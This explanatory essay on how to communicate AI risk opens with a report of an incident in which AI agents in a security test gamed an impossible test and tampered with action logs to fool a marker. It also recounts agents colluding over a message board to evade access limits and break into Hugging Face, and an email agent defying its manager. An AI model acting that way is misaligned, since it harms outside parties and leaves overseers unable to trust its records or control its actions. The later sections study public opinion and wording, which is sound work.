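In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. A heading in the article said the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task".

Wijk and colleagues later reached a different conclusion on both points. By their account, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but their reasoning relied on the false assumption that an automatic marker would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had used a forbidden route. So they looked for a way to fool the marker, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the marker worked.

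The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because it would help the shared search for a way to cheat, and because they generally tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly took part. At least one refused after reasoning that the activity was malicious.

These conclusions about motive are less certain than the numbers because they rest largely on what the agents wrote while working, and the reasons they gave may not be why they acted. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents at work, most of them far too long to read, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI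 could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they marked every cut that mattered to their conclusions.

The agents' behaviour fits the same explanation. Activity around Hugging Face fell on 12 July, after the agents had found little that would help them fool the marker. This is weak evidence, because many of their runs had also ended by then.

### What staff had noticed

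OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May, two months before the attack:

- **8 May:** During training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open. OpenAI had set this impossible task by accident. The agent tried to get around the block on internet access and failed.
- **12–13 May:** Another agent needed a missing file and left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and began writing their own.
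- **26 May:** By now some agents had reached the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and began closing the routes they knew about. The leaders responsible still didn't see how much the message board mattered.
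- **7 July:** The security tests resumed, four days before the attack began.
- **16–17 July:** Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.
- **19–20 July:** Another alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and they found evidence that their own agents were responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

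### The same incident told three ways

A film trailer might go like this:

> A thousand artificial minds, locked in separate cells, discover that they are not alone. One of them takes a name, raises an army and leads it out through the wall. By the time the humans look up, another company has fallen.

This version is right that the agents found each other and organised. One agent reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and another handed out hundreds of assignments. But the agent that started the board named itself after its test task, and the "army" was trying to get a pass mark. The trailer also leaves out the alarms, which makes it seem that the humans had no chance to intervene.

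Someone who blames the company would tell it differently:

OpenAI switched off safeguards and gave its agents tests that many of them couldn't pass honestly. Its staff saw agents break the rules in May, June and early July, fixed part of the problem and carried on testing. The agents attacked another company, and staff realised this nine days after the attack began.

This version shows where people could have prevented the attack, so it is the most useful one for a regulator or a judge. But it doesn't explain why agents with a practice target ended up inside a real company. It also makes the agents sound as passive as water leaking through a bad seal, when they found a new way to exchange messages within days of OpenAI's repairs.

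The third version describes goal-directed behaviour that nobody authorised:

OpenAI's agents had to pass a test, and many couldn't do it within the rules, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. When something blocked them, they worked around it. They also broke into another company's computers when those seemed likely to help.

This one explains why the agents kept going and why they went where they did, and it suggests how agents might behave in the next impossible test. But it leaves out the people who set the test, trained the models and let the testing continue. It also makes the agents sound more united than they were, since they sometimes got in each other's way.

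The last two versions are compatible, because one explains why nobody stopped the agents and the other explains the behavior that needed stopping. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The two versions also share some causes. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents that restarted the message board in July had also gone through training while the earlier board was running, so they may have picked up the habit then. If so, their actions in July resulted partly from what people had overlooked in May.

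Poor oversight and the agents' behaviour are conflicting explanations only if someone claims that one of them is complete. People who consider only the oversight may think better security is enough, or, if they consider only the behaviour, that the company couldn't have done anything. SE Gyges' view that the agents were told to hack and merely hacked the wrong targets isn't quite right, because their instructions named the flaw they had to use and they put enormous effort into getting around that rule.

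### The case against human-like wording

Fortune called the attack a "rogue AI incident". The word "rogue" fits if it just means acting outside what people authorised. But it also brings to mind a rogue employee who was loyal until he chose to betray the firm, which makes the firm a victim.

In September 2026 the Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, warned journalists against this kind of language. It said that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and advised journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

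Anika Collier Navaroli supports the advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. She describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday what the password consisted of. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment". She argues that companies avoid accountability for flaws that people designed into their products when they describe those products as if they were people, and that journalists who borrow the language make this worse.

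The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie have argued against such wording in more detail. With colleagues, they divide it into four kinds: words that present a system as thinking, acting by itself, being alive, or communicating. They have also revived the phrase "wishful mnemonics", which the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in the 1970s for naming part of a program after what its programmer hopes it can do. Readers may assume that a piece of code called "UNDERSTAND" understands something, though the name doesn't show that it does.

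Critics mainly complain that human-like words overstate what AI can do and hide who is responsible. Brookings (2026) makes both complaints, warning that such language can encourage people to trust AI systems too much and, in policy debates, can draw attention away from the developers and institutions behind them.

The complaint about overstating ability is fair when a company says its chatbot "cares" about its customers, but it is less convincing for the Hugging Face attack. Navaroli calls these systems "autocomplete machines", and a reader who took that literally would not expect 700 of them to break into a company together. Her story about the child also weakens her argument. She explains the child's success by pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", and the Associated Press says an AI system doesn't have motivation. Her explanation is still a good one, because the family can infer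 from it that the child will probably get past the next password too.

The complaint about responsibility is stronger, since "AI went rogue" doesn't mention a company. The Bigman team's experiments on hiring discrimination give some reason to worry. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the organisation responsible. But those experiments compared an algorithm with a person, so they don't show that a different verb would have changed people's judgments.

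A writer can also hide responsibility without describing an AI in human terms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described what the company's models did as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and noted that they were running with reduced safeguards. That sentence leaves out that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face" uses a much more human verb but makes clear whose agents they were.

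### When "wants" is useful

The four verbs on the Associated Press list imply different things about a system. Saying that a system "feels" something implies that it has experiences, and nobody has good evidence of that. "Understand" can mean having a certain experience, but it can also mean using information correctly. Current models can often do the second, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as understanding. The advice therefore treats an open question as settled, at least for "understand".

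"Want" also has two meanings. One is to feel desire, and the other is to steer towards an outcome, as even a satnav does. Dennett gave the best-known defence of using the word in this second sense. He distinguished three ways to predict what something, such as a chess computer, will do. Someone could in principle calculate what every electrical signal in the computer will do, but that would take far too long. A programmer could read its code and follow the rules. An ordinary player can assume that it wants to win and knows a lot about chess, and so predict that it won't give away its queen. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance, and thought it justified whenever it predicts well.

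A writer can describe most software without the word "wants" and lose nothing, because somebody wrote the rules and can explain them. AI models are harder to describe without it because nobody wrote their rules. What a model does mostly can't be explained that way, and a statement about what it steers towards may be the best prediction anyone has. A journalist who avoids "wants" needs a replacement that is as useful for prediction, and "the software produced unexpected outputs" is not.

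A writer can check whether "wants" is justified by replacing "the system wants X" with "the system keeps steering towards X when something blocks it" and seeing whether the sentence is still true. It is for "The agents wanted a pass mark", because they tried one route after another, but not for "ChatGPT wants to talk about goblins", which described only a verbal tic.

The check also helps with claims that give the agents the wrong goal. "The agents wanted to escape" predicts that they would have been content once they got past the limits on internet access, but they used that access to work on the test. Another common claim is that they covered their tracks. At least a fifth of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in altering the logs of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in some places, all in small trials. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim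 was to fool the automatic marker, not people. That is still alarming, because people rely on the same logs. But an agent that hides its actions from a marker may behave differently from one that hides them from its owners, and "covered their tracks" could mean either.

"Went rogue" is harder to defend as a shorthand, because it doesn't help predict anything. Readers learn that nobody authorised what the agents did, but not what the agents were trying to achieve or what they might do next. A speaker may still need the phrase, because listeners will use it themselves. The simplest answer is to accept it and add the missing facts: "Yes, in the sense that nobody had approved it. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them."

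The most serious drawback of "wants" is that many listeners will take it to mean a feeling. The experiments with Corion suggested that people who hear that a machine acts for itself tend to assume it also feels, unless told otherwise. So a writer who uses the word should say once, near the beginning, that it describes what the system does.

### An experiment on human-like wording

In June 2026, researchers at New York University and Boston University published an experiment on whether human-like wording changes what people think about AI. The 815 participants were Americans with no background in computer science. Each read three articles and answered questions before and after.

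Four groups read ordinary explanatory articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half read versions with human-like wording and half read plainer versions. For example, a model that "thinks about the problem" in one might "process" it in the other. The fifth group, of 97 people, read warnings instead: an overview of catastrophic risks, an article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail test.

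The researchers measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made one. The calculation depends on how large a difference the researchers expected if the wording mattered, and they assumed a fairly small one. They treated anything below 3 as inconclusive, 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and anything above 10 as strong.

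When they combined the articles on both technologies, they found moderate evidence that the wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 things they measured. The other result, about whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. The 12 included how people ranked the responsibility of users, developers and the AI system itself for various harms, which critics of human-like wording worry about most.

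The results were more mixed on questions about loss of control, such as whether people might one day be unable to turn advanced systems off.

| Comparison | Bayes factor in favour of no effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like or plain wording, both technologies | 7.14 | Moderate evidence of no effect |
| Human-like or plain wording, recommendation systems | 4.88 | Moderate evidence of no effect |
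| Human-like or plain wording, language models | 1.94 | Inconclusive |
| Before and after the warnings | 1.47 | Inconclusive |

The inconclusive result for language models matters because today's agents are built on them. On a five-point scale, agreement that people could lose control fell by 0.29 among those who read the human-like articles about language models, and by 0.41 among those who read the plain ones. For recommendation systems, it fell by 0.75 with the human-like articles and 0.69 with the plain ones. The combined result is so close to zero partly because these two small differences are in opposite directions.

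Agreement fell in every group, including the one that read warnings, probably because the researchers asked different questions the second time. Before reading, participants judged fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell by only 0.14 among those who read the warnings, less than in any other group, so the warnings may have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been. But the test in the last row of the table compares the same people before and after, so it can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the stronger statements.

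The warnings clearly changed opinions on whether AI is good for society, a question that was the same both times. The average rating among people who read them fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while it rose slightly in the other four groups. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was over 147,000. These people were also less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37, though here too the questions had changed.

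Participants also described a picture of somebody talking to a chatbot before reading and a different one afterwards, and an AI model counted the phrases that made the chatbot sound human. People who had read the warnings used more of these phrases the second time. The Bayes factor was 2,671, which is very strong evidence of an increase, although the change of picture may have contributed to it. In the other groups, there was little sign that articles with human-like language led people to use more of it than plain articles did. Stories about AI blackmailing somebody seem to get people to talk about AI as if it were a person, whatever verbs the writer chooses.

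An earlier experiment by Inie, Bender and two colleagues had a similar result. They showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, and people were no more likely overall to trust the products with human-like descriptions. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presenting AI as a companion, which goes further than using a few human verbs, affects which mental abilities people think it has.

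These experiments leave open whether wording can do harm. Participants read a few pages in one sitting, whereas newspaper readers see such language for years. The articles in the June experiment also explained how a technology works, and none of the four ordinary sets was a news report about an accident. A headline that says "AI went rogue" without mentioning OpenAI might well affect whom people blame, but the experiment didn't test one. Still, the results count against the idea that a single "thinks" or "wants" will mislead the public, and they suggest writers should worry more about which facts they include.

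### The metaphors people already use

People would describe AI in human terms even if journalists stopped. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like". After discarding unusable answers, including some that a chatbot had probably written, they sorted about 90% of the remaining 11,790 into 20 common metaphors, such as a tool, a library, a brain, a teacher, a friend, a god and a thief.

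The metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer over the period. To measure human-likeness, the researchers used a language model to test whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as human-like, while "library" doesn't. This method can score thousands of answers, but it measures the metaphor, not the speaker's belief about AI. Somebody who compares AI to a teacher may only mean that it explains things.

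People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Together with the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness, these metaphors accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. As with films, this correlation doesn't show that the metaphors affect trust, since people who already distrust AI are likely to choose an unflattering comparison.

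Human-like metaphors can hide the people responsible, as when someone calls AI a thief. The speaker may be thinking of companies that used artists' work for training without asking. In that case the complaint is about the companies, even though the speaker named the software. An explainer who replies that software can't steal is correct but doesn't address the complaint. It would be better to ask who took what from whom.

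### Rewriting the sentences

A good sentence about an incident says what the system did and who was responsible. The table shows rewrites of some common sentences about the Hugging Face attack and one about the email agent that closed complaints.

| Common wording | Problem | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "AI went rogue and hacked a company." | Mentions neither the developer nor the task | "About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Nobody had told them to, but OpenAI's staff had seen agents break the rules before and had let testing continue." |
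| "The AI wanted to escape." | Names the wrong goal | "OpenAI's agents got past its limits on internet access while they were looking for a way to pass their tests." |
| "The AI didn't know it was hacking." | Contradicts the agents' own reasoning | "In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as outside their task, and then joined it. OpenAI was running them without the safeguards it uses in its public products." |
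| "The AI covered its tracks." | Doesn't say from whom | "Some agents altered records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automatic marking. OpenAI had given many of them tests that they couldn't pass by the rules." |
| "The models' actions were misaligned with their tasks." | Too vague to picture | "The agents broke the rules of their tests and then broke into another company. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent." |
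| "The email agent wants to get rid of complaints." | Sounds like dislike | "The email agent keeps closing complaints, even after its manager forbade it, because the company scored it on how few stayed open." |

The rewrites are too long for a headline, but "OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test" would fit. It is only three words longer than "Rogue AI hacks Hugging Face".

The rewrites keep several human verbs, including "looking for" and "fool", because without them a reader couldn't tell an agent that stumbled into another company's computers from one that spent days finding a way in. They include "apparently" because the evidence for that motive comes from the agents' own writing. When nobody knows why a system did something, the writer can leave out the motive and describe the obstacle the system got around and what it did next.

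## What surveys and experiments show about changing people's minds

An accurate explanation may still have no effect on the people who hear it. Researchers have tried to measure such effects by polling people before and after an argument, showing them headlines, and asking which messages would get them to sign a petition. They haven't all measured the same thing, because "changing people's minds" has several meanings.

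### Four outcomes

Suppose a woman hears how the email agent kept closing complaints. The story could affect her in four ways:

- She understands the argument, and can explain in her own words why the agent did it and what might happen with a different score.
- She believes the risk is high, and puts the chance of a disaster at 20% when she would have said 10% before.
- She ranks the risk as important, and names it when somebody asks what the government should deal with first.
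- She acts, for example by writing to her representative or limiting what the agents at her own company can do.

It seems that people can give quite a high probability to a danger when asked about it, even if they otherwise hardly think about it. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. In an earlier survey, the same organisation asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was around 15%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different countries.

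### Understanding the argument

Researchers have measured understanding least, although it matters most to anyone who wants to explain the risk. In a poll by AI Impacts, people read an argument and then answered the question "Do you understand this argument?", but they may have been wrong about whether they did. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the experiment on human-like wording, included nine comprehension questions. The scores were used only to exclude people who got fewer than seven right, not to compare how well different articles explained anything. A careful reader can also pass such a test by remembering facts, without being able to apply the idea to a new case.

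### Believing that the risk is high

Most studies measure belief, because that takes only one question before the message and one after. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal 2024 poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main one. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Then they read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

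In the main round, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If the arguments had no effect and everyone who changed their answer was equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least as large as the one between 20% and 15% would still appear in roughly one poll in fifteen. People gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included "under 1%", than when they used a slider or typed a number.

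AI Impacts included a decoy among the eleven arguments. It presented the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. People rated this argument the third most compelling, and at least two of the real arguments did less to raise their estimates of the risk. Only about 45 people read each argument, so a second poll might well rank them differently. Perhaps people called the music argument compelling because the claim about music was true. Either way, a high rating doesn't show that anyone followed the reasoning.

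In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who answered, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall. The comparison wasn't randomised and 40 people isn't many, but the result is awkward for an honest explainer, who ought to mention the objections even though they may make the argument less persuasive. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel the effect of seeing the objection and would also teach people more.

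The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. The same commenter had a good explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the chance experts see, while the participants' own answers averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who has just said 24% may take the experts' 5% as a reason to lower her estimate. If she moves a quarter of the way to 5%, she will say about 19%.

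But Jacob Coxon's 10% alarmed people in September 2026, when by this reasoning it should have calmed many of them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outside, people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Their alarm is consistent with the poll answers if people give pollsters higher numbers than they really expect, which the commenter also suspected.

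The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, found a larger change in belief. It showed news articles or videos about the danger to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. They also listed likely causes of extinction before and after seeing the article or video. On average, 40% moved AI up their list or added it, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on what they saw.

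The 40% is less impressive than it sounds because it counts changes in only one direction. Counted that way, the AI Impacts poll would show that 20% of people became more worried and leave out the 15% who became less worried. The 6.8-point rise doesn't have this problem, but there was no control group that read about something else, so some of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. Videos had more effect than articles, but they may also have differed in length, and a commenter who looked through them suspected that length mattered.

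In a small pilot study by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with educational material. He asked people to report how their own concern had changed, which makes it easier for them to give the expected answer.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people who attended a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

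| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers changed most, which makes sense because they had the most to learn, but there were only 15 of them. The fall among experts comes from two people.

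These people were also unusual because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they already put the risk at about 50% before the talk. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same questions twice, an hour apart, in a room where everyone knew what the speaker thought. The size of the change is approximate because people chose from ranges. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% crossed into the next range, which counted as a rise of 20 points.

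Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study of how well the talk worked. He and Kestin describe most of these limitations themselves, and nothing suggests that they misreported the answers. But people with less at stake should also check the result.

Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. It may be, but a good talk can make a subject feel clear whether or not the talk was right. Estimates rose even though Kestin raised several counterarguments, which Soares could answer. This is somewhat encouraging, and it is what the commenter on the AI Impacts poll had hoped for, but the two audiences were too different for it to settle the matter.

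None of these studies checked whether people still held their new beliefs a month later. The Existential Risk Observatory mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted.

### Ranking the risk as important

The 2023 CAIS statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey of 1,101 Americans that year, in which 342 rejected the statement and explained why. Researchers sorted the explanations by theme, and one explanation could fall under several.

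| Reason for rejecting the statement | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't sentient, clever or independent enough | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

At most 8.5% of the people who disagreed with the statement brought up sentience or ability, science fiction or the lack of a body. Many more thought that other dangers were worse or more urgent, and some of them might have accepted every step of the argument about misaligned goals. Explainers spend a lot of effort telling people that a dangerous AI system needs no body or feelings, which answers objections that few of this group raised. People who agreed with the statement may have had their own misconceptions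 about robots, but the researchers didn't sort their answers.

Many of those who said "not yet" seemed to think that this ended the discussion. One had trouble getting Siri to take dictation and concluded that the danger must be far away. An explainer has to say why people would need to prepare early, as with the council that lost its trained staff years before it noticed a problem. Describing the danger more vividly doesn't answer the objection. The objection is also weaker than it was in 2023, since AI systems have improved a great deal.

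The wording of the statement probably affected the answers. It compares AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and many people objected specifically to that comparison. Rethink Priorities points out that these people might still support measures to make AI safer. It also warns that people may have thought of their reasons afterwards, in which case answering those reasons wouldn't change anybody's mind.

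### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics say rogue AI shouldn't become a higher priority, because it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called on people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The article *Big bang, low bar* recounts this call and disagrees with it.

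The critics may mean that people who hear about extinction will worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The first experiment then asked people what AI could cause, the second asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and the third asked all three questions.

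The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of present harms. The last column adjusts for the many tests the researchers ran, some of which would look positive by luck.

| Experiment (all in 2024) | What people rated about present harms | Effect of the extinction headlines | Statistically significant? |
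|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3,000 people | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| May, 3,000 people | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| May | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| June, 4,800 people | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| June | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| June | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't recur in June, when the researchers tested more people. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. These experiments are far better evidence than any of the before-and-after surveys, because the researchers assigned the headlines at random, included a control group, published their predictions in advance and repeated the test.

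But the critics may mean that governments, newspapers and funders have limited time and money and will spend them on the wrong problem. These experiments don't test that claim, because people rated each risk separately and could rate all of them highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from well-documented harms.

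Another version of the claim is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and so draws attention away from the damage AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step and finds a simpler explanation for the first, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract people from present harms. That is a good reason to watch what executives ask for, but teachers and journalists needn't avoid the subject because of it. As Gilardi told the University of Zurich, the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

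### Getting people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages might move people to act, which matters more to a campaigner than what people believe. Two of the team work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the paper's public opinion research. They want the public to demand rules for AI, including rules against catastrophic risks, because they think industry lobbying will otherwise decide the policy.

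In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Jobs came first on average. Children also did very well, and the three messages on that theme scored about the same. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of people.

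This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them excellent, but it gives only a ranking. People who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages and people who would never sign anything both have to reject one message in each set of four. The researchers wanted to know what would make people act, but they recorded choices on a screen. A message about jobs may not lead to action, because people in the focus groups who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

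Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

- People avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves by dismissing the message.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapid progress feels unrealistic. Something that doubles every four months will be 512 times as large after three years, but a person who adds the first increase nine times will expect it to be 10 times as large.
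- They engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The message test didn't measure any of these reasons, so it can't show which is right. The least convincing is that people avoid the subject of death. Trippenbach and colleagues' best example of a story that gripped the public is the suicide of a teenager who had been confiding in a chatbot. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about extinction, though both subjects are grim. The lack of any connection to people's own lives fits the results better.

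In *The As-If Machine* (October 2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether making a remote danger personal changes what people want done about it. Some participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with the help of an AI system. In one experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. The comparison groups either read a story by an expert or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

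Compared with the unrelated writing, writing the story made both dangers feel closer, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations, which are large effects. It also increased support for protecting satellites by 0.67, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, small enough to be chance. So people can come to feel that a danger is much closer without changing their views on policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected views on satellites to change more because the subject is less polarised, and people who knew little about science funding did change their views somewhat. Neither experiment was about rogue AI, which could resemble either subject, because few people have firm views on how to control AI agents but the issue is becoming more partisan.

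The Seismic Foundation's advice also has a drawback for anyone trying to explain the risk. A parent who supports regulation because chatbots might harm children has a good reason, but hasn't learned why an AI agent might work around its owner's orders. Campaigners who lead with jobs but mainly hope to prevent a takeover also risk looking evasive once people find out.

### Whether events have overtaken the message test

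Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that years of prominent warnings about extinction had produced no mass mobilisation, and that people hardly ever searched for "AI extinction" online. Then came the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* describes two parents who approached a congressman at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. Soares, who had been giving the same warning for years, said it "never broke containment until now". Within about 48 hours of Coxon's warning, as Fortune (2026) reported, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. In a Politico poll that month, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, with little difference between the parties, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But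 Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*

Warnings of extinction can now get the public's attention, but the ranking of messages may not have changed. People can be much more worried about extinction than they were in 2025 and still find jobs and children a better reason to sign something. Only repeating the test could show whether they do.

In 2026, a consultancy's focus groups provided a rough, unplanned comparison between warnings from AI executives and an account of a real attack. In late July, separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By the second round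 in August, details of the Hugging Face attack had come out, and the consultancy replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

This fits the poor result for expert opinion in the AI Impacts poll. Trippenbach and colleagues, like Drezner, also think that people judge a danger by the examples that come to mind, and the new script gave participants a real example, while the old one contained only other people's warnings. But the consultancy changed other parts of the script at the same time, used different groups and published no numbers, so the attack may not fully explain the better result. In the new script, the consultancy also admitted that the subject sounds like Hollywood, and participants then began naming films, including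 *The Terminator* and *2001*.

The order of the successful script suggests that one message can combine the themes. It began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, went on to Hugging Face, and only then said that AI could threaten humanity. The focus groups also supported specific rules, such as a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. It may therefore be possible to win support for a kill switch without convincing people that AI could end the world.

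## How to write and test an explanation

Organisations that warn the public about a danger often ask technical experts what to say, then pass the draft around their own staff for approval. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, point out that these staff may know very little about what the readers believe or need. If the warning fails, its makers can easily decide that the readers were stupid or hysterical. People who explain rogue AI run the same risk when they guess that the public imagines angry robots and write to correct that image.

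### Five steps

Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed an alternative at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and set it out in their 2002 book *Risk Communication*. They start from the reader's mental model, the picture a person uses to explain and predict how something behaves. Their standard example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer.

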